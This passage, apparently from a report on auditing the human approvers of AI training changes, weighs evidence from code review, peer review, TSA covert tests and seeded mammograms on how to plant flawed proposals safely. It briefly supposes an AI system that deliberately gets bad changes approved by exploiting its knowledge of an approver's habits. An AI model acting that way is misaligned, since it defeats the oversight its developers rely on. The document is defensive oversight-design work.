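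The lasting change may have been a lower threshold for rejection rather than a better ability to tell good papers from bad. The trial had no control papers, so it can't separate the two, but a study of code review gives some reason to suspect a lower threshold. Researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of the developers found all seven, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

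Other attempts at training have had no better results. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomised trials with 616 reviewers, covering workshops, home study, mentoring and feedback from editors, and found no overall improvement in review quality. The trials' results varied, so some kinds of training may still work. Cochrane reviewed 10 studies and concluded that training may make reviewers slightly better at detecting errors.

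In the BMJ trial, about four in five people in each training group thought their reviews would improve, but the training helped less than they expected. So a company should not judge its own course by asking approvers whether they found it useful.

### Time and experience

None of these experiments randomly assigned review time, so the evidence about its effect is indirect. In the 2022 security experiment, people who spent longer on the review were more likely to notice the private data in the log, and people who reported longer interruptions were less likely to. Neither review time nor interruption length was significantly associated with finding MD5. This may be because a reviewer either recognises the name MD5 or doesn't, but has to follow the code for several steps to work out what ends up in the log.

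If that is right, extra time will help an approver most with flaws that can be found only by comparing several files, such as the outdated list of test problems in the worked example. But the people who took longer may also have been more careful, so making everyone take longer might help less.

Reviewers in the BMJ trial spent just under two hours on a paper. They spent less time on the third paper than on either of the others, yet found slightly more errors in it. The papers were different, so the third could have been easier.

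In the 2022 experiment, neither total years as a developer nor years of using the language had a significant effect on what reviewers caught, and the most experienced of the 30 hired developers were not necessarily the most accurate. Familiarity with the particular problem seems to matter more. The only person who noticed the private data in the log without being asked to look for security problems worked at a bank that sent its staff warning emails about that mistake.

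A company could copy the bank with little effort by sending its approvers a short account of every training change it later had to undo. Approvers would recognise those cases, so the company would have to keep them out of the test or at least score them separately.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose that each reviewer catches a share *C* of the flaws, and that either of two reviewers can stop a proposal. If their misses are independent, meaning that a flaw missed by one is no more likely than any other to get past the other, the pair catches

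1 − (1 − *C*)²

With a *C* of 30%, two reviewers would catch 51% and three would catch 66%.

Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because some flaws are harder than others. If one reviewer misses a flaw, it is more likely to be a hard one, and the other reviewer will probably miss it too. For two equally skilled reviewers who work separately, the share becomes

1 − (1 − *C*)² − *V*

Here *V* is the variance, across flaws, in a reviewer's chance of catching a flaw. Suppose each reviewer has a 55% chance of catching each of half the flaws and a 5% chance of catching each of the rest. The average is still 30%, but *V* is 0.25², or about 6 percentage points, so the pair catches 45% instead of 51%.

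| Number of reviewers | All flaws equally hard | Half at 55%, half at 5% | Everyone misses the same flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 70% | 30% |

The loss is modest with two reviewers and severe with ten, who together catch nearly all of the easier flaws but only 40% of the harder ones.

The same arithmetic applied to the 2022 security experiment shows that a good instruction can achieve much more than an extra person. Two reviewers told nothing about security would have had a 6% chance of catching the private data in the log, while one reviewer who had received the request had a 46% chance. Matching that would take about 20 reviewers without the request. For MD5, it would take about four. The figure of 20 is imprecise because it depends on the single person from the bank, but the conclusion would hold even if the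 figure were far off.

Adding a second approver can also increase false rejections. Approver A from the first section catches 60% of flawed proposals and rejects 10% of sound ones. Two approvers like A who make mistakes independently would together catch 84% of flawed proposals and reject 19% of sound ones. If A alone were strict enough to reject 19% of sound proposals, A would catch only about 74% of flawed ones. The second approver therefore makes review better at telling flawed proposals from sound ones as well as stricter, provided the two don't share too many blind spots.

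Reviewers of scientific papers raise different points. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. One human reviewer raised about a quarter of the points that another raised. On a separate measure of overlap, pairs of human reviewers scored 3% and pairs of AI reviewers scored 21%.

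The 3% supports only limited conclusions, because these were natural flaws and some may have escaped every reviewer. Two people can write completely different comments and both miss an error that invalidates the paper. Reviewers' decisions can also differ a great deal. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which separate committees judged the same submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

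For a company that wants to use several models as extra reviewers, these results favour pairing a person with a model over pairing two models. The three AI reviewers repeated one another much more than the humans did, even though they came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. No human had raised about a quarter of the AI criticisms, and the best model, GPT-5.2, scored above the top-rated human on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence. Newer models may well find more, but the company would have to measure whether their misses overlap less.

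Reviewers may also share fewer misses if each looks for a different class of defect. In Porter's experiments in the 1990s, this raised a team's detection by roughly a third, though some later replications found no gain. One approver could check the data while another checks whether the comparison is fair. Medical journals do something similar when they add a statistician to the usual reviewers, which was among the more promising measures in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

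Splitting the work only helps if both people do their share. In the 2022 experiment, three reviewers who hadn't been asked to check security said that finding the MD5 flaw wasn't their responsibility, and one assumed that there would be a separate security assessment. An approver who knows that a colleague will also read the proposal may likewise assume that someone else will check it. A company with two approvers should test them together, under its normal rules, because multiplying their individual miss rates wouldn't account for this effect.

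Much AI-written code doesn't get a second reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that for 40.1% of code changes written by AI agents in public projects, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had requested it. The figure for changes written by people was 21.5%. The paper also reports that the share of AI-written changes merged into these projects without any human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes.

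### How closely these tasks resemble approving a training change

An approver has to do some code review and some paper review. Finding a script that swaps two labels is like code review. Noticing that the new method had 40 rounds of tuning and the old one had none is like spotting biased randomization in a medical trial, because both flaws make the comparison unfair before anybody collects a result. For a flaw in the evidence, 30% is a reasonable first guess at an approver's catch rate, but only a first guess. For a flaw in the code, catch rates vary too widely to give even a first guess without knowing the flaw and the approver's instructions.

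The experiments were easier than real approval in some ways. The code was short and self-contained, and everything a reviewer needed was on the screen, whereas a training change may depend on millions of documents, too many for anyone to read. Experts also already understood the kinds of flaws that were planted, and both security flaws in the 2022 experiment belonged to categories on a published list of common risks. With a new training method, even specialists may disagree about what a flaw would look like. Every piece of work in the experiments contained a planted flaw, but an approver may read only sound proposals for weeks.

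In other ways the reviewers' tasks were harder than an approver's. A peer reviewer usually has only the paper, and the code reviewers had to assume that the program ran and passed its tests. An approver can search the training data, ask for another run or question the team that submitted the proposal. These checks could raise the catch rate well above the figures for peer review, but only if the approver has time to do them and does. Testers should therefore record which checks each approver ran.

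Reviewers' motivation could have affected the results in either direction. The code reviewers were volunteers who earned a five-dollar donation to charity. The BMJ reviewers were unpaid and knew the papers were part of a study, which Schroter and colleagues thought could have made them careless or unusually careful. An approver has a reason to be careful, to protect their job, but also a reason to hurry, because colleagues are waiting for an answer.

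Finally, a peer reviewer only advises. An editor reads several reviews before deciding, so someone else may still catch an error that one reviewer misses. But if a company's approver is the last person to look at a training change, a 30% catch rate means seven in ten flawed changes go ahead.

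## Placing flawed proposals in live review

Most of the reviewers in those experiments knew they were taking part in a study. A test in live review measures reviewers during their ordinary work, so its results better reflect their everyday performance. It's also riskier, because the testers have to deceive colleagues and put defective proposals into a system that turns approved proposals into training runs.

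Airports have faced similar problems for years. In the United States, undercover testers try to carry fake bombs and other banned items past Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners.

### The 2015 and 2017 airport tests

In 2015, testers from the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, got mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The figure comes from *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015), an ABC News story that relied on officials briefed on a secret report. One tester set off a metal detector, and the pat-down that followed missed a fake bomb taped to his back. The checkpoints stopped about 4% of the threats, though with so few tests the true rate could be several points higher.

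John Roth, the department's inspector general, described the tests to Congress without giving any numbers. *TSA* (Roth, 2015) reports that auditors tested eight airports and that the results were "disappointing and troubling" and consistent across all eight. The failures involved technology and procedures as well as human error. Roth (2016) added that the tests also evaluated the software that helps screeners recognise threats. The 4% is therefore a catch rate for the whole checkpoint, and nobody outside the government can tell how much of the failure was due to the screeners. If a company's automatic checks also examine the planted proposals, the testers should record whether the software or the approver stopped each one.

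The evidence for the 2017 round is weaker. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quoted a source who said that screeners, equipment or procedures had failed more than half the time. When ABC News asked whether the failure rate was 80%, the source replied, "You are in the ballpark." The public summary from the DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) mentions vulnerabilities and eight recommendations, but no failure rate.

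The government withholds these results partly because they would show an attacker what gets through, but that secrecy can go too far. In March 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that the department had restricted a key finding from its latest tests to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. A company also has reason to keep the details of flaws its approvers missed confidential, but the people responsible for the approval process need to see them.

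### Whether the testers knew too much

The TSA has objected that expert testers make screening look worse than it is. In 2013, John Pistole, then its head, called the agency's own testers "super terrorists". Fishel and colleagues recount his argument that the testers knew the screening rules exactly and could hide things in ways that "not even the best terrorists" could.

Roth replied to this kind of objection in 2015 by pointing out that the inspector general's testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training. That is a good answer for the 2015 tests, but Pistole had been talking about a different team, so both could be right. We also can't tell from Roth's answer how well the auditors hid the items.

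Whether testers should use inside knowledge of an approver's habits depends on what the test is meant to measure. If the company wants to know how well approvers catch honest mistakes, testers shouldn't use it. A tester who knows that one approver never opens the settings file could put every flaw there and get a catch rate close to zero. But if the company is worried about an AI system that deliberately gets bad changes approved, some inside knowledge is realistic, because the system may have read hundreds of the approver's past decisions. Testers should write down what they knew about the approver and report the two kinds of test separately.

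### Who should run the test

The TSA also tests its own screeners, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the results unreliable. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) describes a programme of about 6,500 tests a year, in which airports recruited local people to carry banned items through screening. In 2015, the TSA hired a contractor to run the same type of test at 40 airports. Screeners did worse against the contractor's testers, and the TSA concluded that its earlier pass rates had probably been too high.

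TSA officials suspected that screeners had recognised the local testers. Seven of the ten airports GAO contacted had trouble finding people the screeners wouldn't know, and some borrowed staff from other government agencies. Zenko infers in *How Not to Red Team* that testers may also have tipped off screeners they knew, but GAO didn't find this. The comparison between the local and contractor tests is also limited, because the contractor's tests came later and the size of the gap in results is secret.

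A later audit, GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), gives stronger evidence because headquarters staff and local staff were by then running the same tests over the same periods. In each of three six-month periods, checkpoint screeners caught a smaller share of the headquarters team's items than of the local team's. For checked baggage, the two teams' results were close. This fits the idea that checkpoint screeners were recognising the local testers, since screeners who examine checked bags don't usually meet the passenger.

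GAO's staff also found that screeners could recognize local tests. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the test. At another, a screener said the testers always used the same bag. Screeners passed every local test that GAO watched but failed many of the headquarters tests.

An approver's manager is like the local airport officials, who were responsible for both the screening and the testing of it. The manager knows the approver, may work in the same office and looks better if the catch rate is high. A senior executive outside the approver's department, or an outside auditor with the company's written permission, should therefore authorise the test. If the company has to use local testers, it can have outsiders run part of the test and compare the results, as the TSA did.

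### Who should know about it

At San Francisco airport, staff deliberately warned screeners about testers. According to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006), control-room staff tracked testers on surveillance cameras and on foot between August 2003 and May 2004, and sent their descriptions to the checkpoints. They stopped after a control-room employee refused to take part. Supervisors were still told when a test was starting until the airport banned that too in January 2005.

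A much wider leak occurred in April 2006, when a TSA office sent about 388 employees an email describing two undercover testers and their methods. The testers had visited only three of the 14 airports on their list. A senior official recalled the message within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had received it, and nobody told the inspector general. The TSA denied any intent to warn screeners and said that airport police had already spread the news, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009).

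Both episodes involved uncertainty about who was running the tests. San Francisco began alerting checkpoints after journalists tested them without permission. The manager who passed on the 2006 warning said he had thought the testers might be unauthorised, but the inspector general didn't accept that explanation. A company could have the same problem if an approver finds a planted flaw, suspects sabotage and reports it. Someone in security has to be able to check quickly whether the proposal is part of a test, or the company may shut down real work to investigate.

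The inspector general concluded that only the airport police and the TSA's director at the airport should have advance notice. TSA rules require some notice for the testers' own safety, since they are carrying what look like bombs. In a company, the list might look like this:

| Person | What they know beforehand |
|---|---|
| Senior executive who authorises the test | Its purpose, dates and size |
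| Two testers | Everything |
| Person who controls the release of approved changes | Which proposals are planted |
| Head of security | How to check whether a suspicious proposal is planted |
| Employee who submits a planted proposal | That this proposal is a test |
| Approver, approver's manager and other reviewers | Only that tests take place |

The testers should also keep the list of planted proposals where the company's AI agents can't read it. Otherwise, an agent that helps approvers summarise proposals could mention that one of them is a test.

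Secrecy doesn't last long once a test begins. GAO watched one TSA team notify the airport's director just before testing two checkpoints at once, then leave because word would soon spread to the other checkpoints. Approvers who work together will talk too, so testers shouldn't explain the test to anyone until everyone in the round has finished.

### Projected threat images

Airports have a cheaper test, called threat image projection, that doesn't need undercover staff. The software mentioned earlier adds an image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and afterwards shows the screener whether a threat image was there. Radiologists have had test images mixed into their work in a similar way.

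The method both trains screeners and measures their performance. Real bombs are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no practice or feedback. At many European airports, screeners whose scores fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

The projected images aren't always convincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 of them. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, because the threat looked badly inserted or was somewhere no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 8% for threats inside bags and 65% for threats among loose items in a tray.

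Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think such scores probably overstate how well screeners would detect real threats, because the unrealistic images should be easier to spot. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected images also tend to do well on a certification test.

| | Projected images | Undercover testers |
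|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low for each image once the software is running | Staff time, travel and props for every test |
| Volume | At one European airport, each threat image appeared about 376 times a year on average | About 6,500 local tests a year at nearly 440 US airports, or 15 per airport |
| Realism | Varies, and is poorest for loose items | High if screeners don't recognise the tester or the bag |
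| What it tests | One person's reading of a picture | Screeners, equipment and procedures together |
| When the screener finds out | Immediately | At a meeting after the test |

Tests that are easy to run can also stop without anyone noticing. GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports reported no projected-image results in 2013. One cause was that the software didn't work with some new X-ray machines, so airports had switched it off.

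A company could build something similar for training changes. The review software would take a real proposal and show the approver an altered version, for example one with an outdated list of test problems in the settings file. The author, timing and history would be genuine. The real proposal would stay unchanged, just as the fake gun on a screener's X-ray image isn't in the passenger's bag. After the approver decided, the software would reveal the alteration and ask for a new decision on the real version.

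This would work only for flaws that are visible on the screen. If the approver searched the actual training data, they would find nothing wrong, and if they questioned the person who submitted the proposal, the two would be talking about different files. To test whether approvers investigate, testers need to plant a complete proposal.

### Getting a planted proposal into the queue

A planted proposal needs a consistent history, much as an undercover airport tester needs a detailed story about why they are travelling. The invented proposal from earlier, a new filter for mathematical web pages that lets test problems into the training data, should come from the AI system that usually designs data filters, through an employee who usually submits its work. The trial run, earlier drafts and final files should have dates in a believable order.

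An employee has to agree before a flawed proposal is submitted under their name, because colleagues may think less of someone who submits a bad proposal. Inventing an employee is a poor alternative, since the approver can look up the name. Testers should also use several submitters and vary the day and time of submission, or approvers will learn to recognise the test proposals.

An approver may notice that a planted proposal differs from the AI's usual length, layout or tone. If the AI normally writes two pages and the testers write five, the approver may become suspicious because of the length rather than the flaw. To check for this, the testers can mix planted and real proposals and ask a few uninvolved colleagues which ones look staged, without mentioning the flaws. If the colleagues do better than chance, the testers should rewrite the planted proposals.

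The approver may ask questions before deciding. The submitter should answer truthfully about the files and carry out any check the approver requests. If the approver asks for a search of the training data for the June test problems, the submitter should run it and report that it found 900 of the 1,000. If the submitter falsely claimed that the search found nothing, the exercise would instead test whether the approver believes a lying colleague.

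### Making sure an approved flaw can't run

The best protection is to require a key, as well as approval, to start a run. A release program would check every approved proposal, real or planted, against the testers' list of planted proposals. If the proposal wasn't on the list, the program would issue a key for that exact version. The training computers would reject any job without a key. If the program crashed or couldn't read the list, it would issue no keys, so nothing would run.

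A simpler system might run every approved job except those on a list of forbidden ones. That would be unsafe, because if the list didn't load, any approved job with a planted flaw would run too.

Copying is harder to control. Another employee or an AI agent might see the approved filter and reuse its code in a real proposal, which would then get its own key. The planted files should therefore sit in separate storage that the approver can open but the training computers can't. The testers should also search new proposals for the planted code during the test and for some time afterwards. They need to delete the small model they trained to produce the trial results, so nobody uses it by mistake.

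Before the first real test, the testers should rehearse with a harmless proposal. Someone who knows about the rehearsal approves it, and the testers confirm that no training run starts. They should repeat the rehearsal whenever the company changes its review or training systems.

If a planted flaw starts running, the company should stop the run, discard the resulting model and suspend testing until it understands what went wrong. Because no safeguard is perfect, some flaws, such as a change that disables the monitoring of an AI system, shouldn't go into a live queue at all. The company can test approvers on such changes in a separate practice system, although the approvers will then know it's an exercise.

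### Withdrawing the proposal and correcting the record

Once the approver has decided, the testers should work through these steps:

1. Put the proposal on hold immediately, whatever the decision. Real proposals should sometimes go on hold too, so that the status doesn't reveal the test.
2. Save the decision, the comments, the time taken and a list of the checks the approver ran.
3. Find out whether anyone has copied the proposal or started work that depends on it, and stop that work.
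4. When the round ends, meet the approver, explain the flaw and show where the evidence was. Tell everyone else who spent time on the proposal.
5. Mark the proposal as planted in the company's records and remove it from its approval statistics.
6. Remove the proposal and its trial results from any material that the company uses to train or instruct AI systems.

Without the last step, an AI system that learns from past approvals could treat a planted flaw that reviewers approved as an example of good work. The testers should keep the original entry and attach a note instead of deleting it, because an auditor who later found a gap in the record couldn't tell whether the company had removed a test or hidden a mistake.

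Control proposals should go through the same steps. If sound proposals went ahead and flawed ones disappeared, approvers would soon work out which were which.

At the meeting, the testers should ask whether and when the approver suspected a test. They shouldn't use that flaw on the same person again. According to GAO's 2019 report, one TSA team excludes results from screeners who have already faced the same item, and it writes its exclusion rules before testing so that nobody can drop inconvenient results afterwards.

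### The Linux episode

The best-known case of planting flaws without consent involved Linux, an operating system whose core, the kernel, is written by volunteers and company engineers. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to send the kernel's maintainers a few deliberately flawed patches, or proposed code changes, to see whether reviewers would notice. The researchers said that as soon as a maintainer approved a patch by email, they revealed the flaw and asked the maintainer not to use the patch.

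No deliberately flawed patch entered the kernel, according to a May 2021 report by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which represents kernel developers. But the researchers had no control over what maintainers did with an approved patch. They relied on an email to keep the flaws out, and a flaw could have entered the kernel if that email was late or missed.

The dispute became public in April 2021, after a student from the same research group sent more patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, believed they were another experiment. He asked developers to stop accepting patches from the university and began a review of its earlier work, which covered 435 contributions. Most were sound, but 39 needed fixing. The heads of the university's computer science department suspended this line of research, and the researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

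The university's ethics board had decided that the study wasn't research on human subjects. Many maintainers disagreed, since the researchers had used their time and trust without asking. In their apology, the researchers said they hadn't asked permission because the maintainers would then have looked for flawed patches. That concern is reasonable, but it doesn't justify experimenting on people who never agreed to any test. The kernel's guidelines now require researchers to get developers' explicit agreement before experimenting on them.

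Unlike the researchers, a company pays its approvers for their time and controls what runs. A secret test could still cause the same kind of damage, because approvers who discover it may start to treat colleagues' ordinary mistakes as tricks, as Kroah-Hartman did with the student's patches.

### General notice without specific notice

A reasonable compromise is to tell approvers that tests take place without telling them when, or which proposals are planted. The notice could be short:

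> During the next year, some proposals in your queue will be tests, some flawed and some sound. We won't tell you which proposals are tests until afterwards. Test proposals can't reach a training run, but you should treat every proposal as real. If you'd prefer not to take part, you can tell us and we'll leave your decisions out of the results.

The notice should also explain who will see individual results and what they may use them for. Everyone who might spend time on a planted proposal, including other reviewers, should receive the notice. People who object need a real way to opt out, since employees may find it hard to refuse a request from their employer. The testers should report how many people opt out, because the least confident approvers may be the most likely to do so.

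Telling approvers that tests may occur could make them more careful, but this matters less if testing is permanent, because the catch rate then reflects their normal working conditions. If the company tests for one month and then stops, the catch rate may overstate how well approvers perform afterward. The notice also shouldn't say what kinds of flaw to expect, because a hint of that sort greatly raised detection in the 2022 code-review experiment.

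Some approvers may relax instead, thinking a suspicious proposal is probably a test and can't do harm, so the notice tells them to treat every proposal as real. If an approver asks whether a proposal is a test, the testers should decline to answer, even when it isn't. Otherwise approvers could ask about every proposal and work out which ones were planted.

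## How the rarity of flaws changes what approvers catch

How often testers plant flawed proposals affects the share that approvers catch, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. An approver who catches most planted flaws in a month when one in five proposals has one may catch a much smaller share of flaws in an ordinary month, when perhaps one in a hundred proposals is flawed.

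### Rare targets in the laboratory

In the best-known experiment, published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that the volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. A later version with guns and knives in simulated baggage gave similar results.

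These experiments take a lot of time. Wolfe (2016) explains in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that his team could show ordinary volunteers 2,000 pictures with rare targets, but could never have asked busy radiologists to read thousands of images in an afternoon.

The smartphone game *Airport Scanner* later supplied data on much rarer targets. Its players look for 78 kinds of illegal item in X-rays of bags. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of these searches in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Unfamiliarity may explain some of this gap, because players who have hardly ever seen an item may not know what it looks like. Approvers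 could likewise fail to recognise an unusual flaw.

### Planted cancers in a hospital's screening work

In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) ran what was in effect a seeded-flaw test on radiologists who screen for breast cancer. Birdwell, a radiologist, chose 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without. Some of the cancers had been found at screening. The other cancer cases were mammograms taken a year or two before diagnosis, on which the original reader had missed a cancer that was visible in hindsight. The 50 normal cases, equivalent to control proposals, came from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two more years.

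The researchers gave each case an invented name, date of birth and identification numbers, and a suitable medical history. They added the cases to the hospital's ordinary queue over nine months. The radiologists read these images in batches, hours or days after the hospital had taken them, so they wouldn't expect to meet the patient. The researchers also blocked the planted cases from receiving an official interpretation. If a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on a planted case, the researchers revealed that it was part of the study, but they didn't tell radiologists who passed a planted cancer.

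All 14 radiologists had consented in writing, so they had general notice of the test, but none reported recognising a planted case.

The planted cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. These rounded figures imply that the service read roughly 7,000 real mammograms during the study, about 20 of them with cancer. The planted cancers therefore outnumbered the real ones by more than two to one, though the researchers added them slowly enough that nobody noticed.

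Nine months after the last planted case, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

| | Screening work, about 1% cancers | Laboratory session, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. In the laboratory, six readers viewed a set of images in which cancers were common. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed during screening, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

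Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. They couldn't control which radiologist received which planted case, so they treated the whole practice as a single reader. The pattern was the same among the six radiologists who took part in both settings. Varying only the number of cancers would have been impractical. If even 10% of the clinic's mammograms had shown cancer, the radiologists would have noticed at once, and a laboratory session with 1% cancers would have needed thousands of normal images.

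They also argue that motivation can't explain the result, because people should try harder when they believe a patient is real. But the consequences of a false alarm could explain part of it. A false alarm in the clinic sends a healthy woman for more tests, while one in the laboratory has no consequences, so readers may report more doubtful cases in the laboratory regardless of how common cancer is. Similarly, an approver in a practice session can reject a sound proposal without delaying anyone's work.

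The researchers suggest that hospitals could use the method as a routine audit. Its advantage is that auditors know which patients have cancer. Hospitals otherwise estimate how many cancers they miss by re-examining earlier images, and those estimates range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewer knows that the patient later had cancer. A company that rereads old approvals after a training run goes wrong has the same problem, because a flaw looks much more obvious to someone who already knows about it.

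### Why people miss more when targets are rare

Most researchers think rarity raises people's threshold for reporting a target but leaves their sensitivity about the same. People then miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large rise in the threshold when targets were rare, but no consistent change in sensitivity. The threshold rose more when the gap in prevalence was larger, and professionals did not differ significantly from novices.

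The true shift may be somewhat smaller than their average. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Also, more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons lacked the data needed to include them.

A higher threshold is often reasonable. Approver A from the first section catches 60% of flawed proposals and rejects 10% of sound ones. If 10 of every 1,000 proposals are flawed, A will reject 6 flawed proposals and 99 sound ones, so about 94% of A's rejections will be mistakes. Colleagues will complain, and A will probably become more lenient. Being more lenient avoids a lot of wasted work, but A will also approve some flawed proposals that A would have rejected before.

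A change in threshold explains only part of the mammogram results. By the formulas given earlier, the radiologists' threshold fell from 0.16 in the clinic to −0.28 in the laboratory, and their sensitivity rose from 1.37 to 1.79. If only the threshold had changed, misses would have fallen from 30% to about 23% as false alarms rose from 20% to 27%, but they fell to 12%. The rest of the drop looks like an improvement in sensitivity, although with only 50 cases of each kind in the clinic, that improvement could easily be chance.

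People may also stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes that searchers' minds wander more often when targets are rare. The remedy would depend on the cause. A stricter manager could lower an approver's threshold, but that wouldn't help much if the approver had stopped paying attention.

### Evidence that limits the effect

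Some of the misses in the laboratory happened because people pressed the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to search pictures for tools, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. The people without this option missed 10% of the tools when 50% of the pictures contained one, 19% when 10% did, and 31% when 2% did. The people with the option missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the differences between these three rates were not statistically significant. Many had apparently pressed "absent" out of habit and seen the tool just afterwards.

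People in that experiment took less than three seconds per picture on average, while an approver who spends an hour on a proposal is unlikely to approve it by reflex. But slips can't explain all the misses, because a 2009 experiment by Wolfe's group found that people often missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct their answers.

Studies of radiologists have had mixed results. In 2003, David Gur and colleagues reported that 14 readers of chest images told abnormal cases from normal ones equally well at five levels of prevalence, which is compatible with a change in threshold alone. But a later reanalysis, *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, found that readers gave slightly higher confidence ratings when abnormalities were rarer. When the share of images with a lung nodule fell from 21% to 2%, the average rating rose from about 53 to 58 for images that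 had a nodule and from 15 to 20 for images that didn't. Evans and colleagues cite the reanalysis as consistent with a change in threshold, but higher ratings would normally lead to fewer misses, not more.

In *The "laboratory" effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, this time in a set with extra cancers. On average, the radiologists had performed significantly better in the clinic, so a laboratory session with many cancers doesn't always improve their results.

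Feedback may explain some of the disagreement. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, asked about 100 people to search for a letter T among Ls and told them after each answer whether it was right. They missed more Ts when 20% of the displays had one than when 80% did. For another group of about 100 who received no feedback, rarity didn't reliably increase misses, but they raised more false alarms. Cox suggests that people without feedback suspect they are missing targets and become less strict about what counts as one. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, found that experts and novices adjusted their threshold only when they received feedback.

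Approvers get misleading feedback. After they approve a flawed change, normal-looking scores may seem to confirm that it was sound. When they reject a change, nobody runs it, so they may never learn whether they were right. Approvers probably come to believe that flaws are rarer than they are and become more lenient as a result, but none of these studies tested that kind of feedback.

### How often to plant flaws

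Suppose 1 in 100 real proposals is flawed and approver A's usual rates, 60% and 10%, still apply when flaws are that rare. The testers add flawed proposals at one of three rates, along with an equal number of controls. The table shows what A sees while reviewing 1,000 real proposals.

| Planted flaws per 100 real proposals | Total proposals | Flawed proposals, natural and planted | Share flawed | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
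|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 60% | 10% |
| 1 | 1,020 | 20 | 2% | 65% | 13% |
| 5 | 1,100 | 60 | 5.5% | 73% | 18% |
| 20 | 1,400 | 210 | 15% | 80% | 24% |

The last two columns assume that A's sensitivity stays the same and that A's threshold falls by 0.14 each time the odds of a flaw double. That figure reproduces the change from 31% to 10% in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment. The missed cancers in the hospital study imply a smaller shift of about 0.10, which would put A's catch rate at 75% instead of 80% with the densest seeding. No one knows how far an approver's threshold really moves, so the table is only an illustration.

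In this example, a company that planted 20 flaws per 100 real proposals would measure an 80% catch rate, although A normally catches 60%. A would also reject about 140 more of the 990 sound real proposals than usual. Testers should therefore plant flaws sparsely enough that the approver notices little change in the queue, and report the seeding rate with the catch rate.

Announcing a test's dates could distort the result in the same direction. Reed, Ryan and colleagues, in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, gave 22 radiologists the same 30 chest X-rays, half abnormal, but told them to expect different numbers of abnormal ones. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* used data from this study and a similar one by the same group. Radiologists who expected 9 abnormal images spent 8 to 10 seconds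 on each normal one, while those who expected 22 spent 17 to 18 seconds. The extra time may not have helped much, since Health Imaging's *Radiology* reports no significant difference in overall accuracy in the first study. Still, approvers who know they are being tested that week will probably read more slowly than usual.

Nobody knows what share of everyday proposals are flawed, so the testers have to guess. They could count the proposals that approvers rejected for good reason over the past year, add the changes that the company later had to undo, and treat the total as the minimum number of flawed proposals.

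### Planted flaws also change where people look

Dense seeding is less of a problem if it's permanent, because approvers are then tested under the same conditions they normally work in. But the higher catch rate may apply only to the kinds of flaw that the testers plant.

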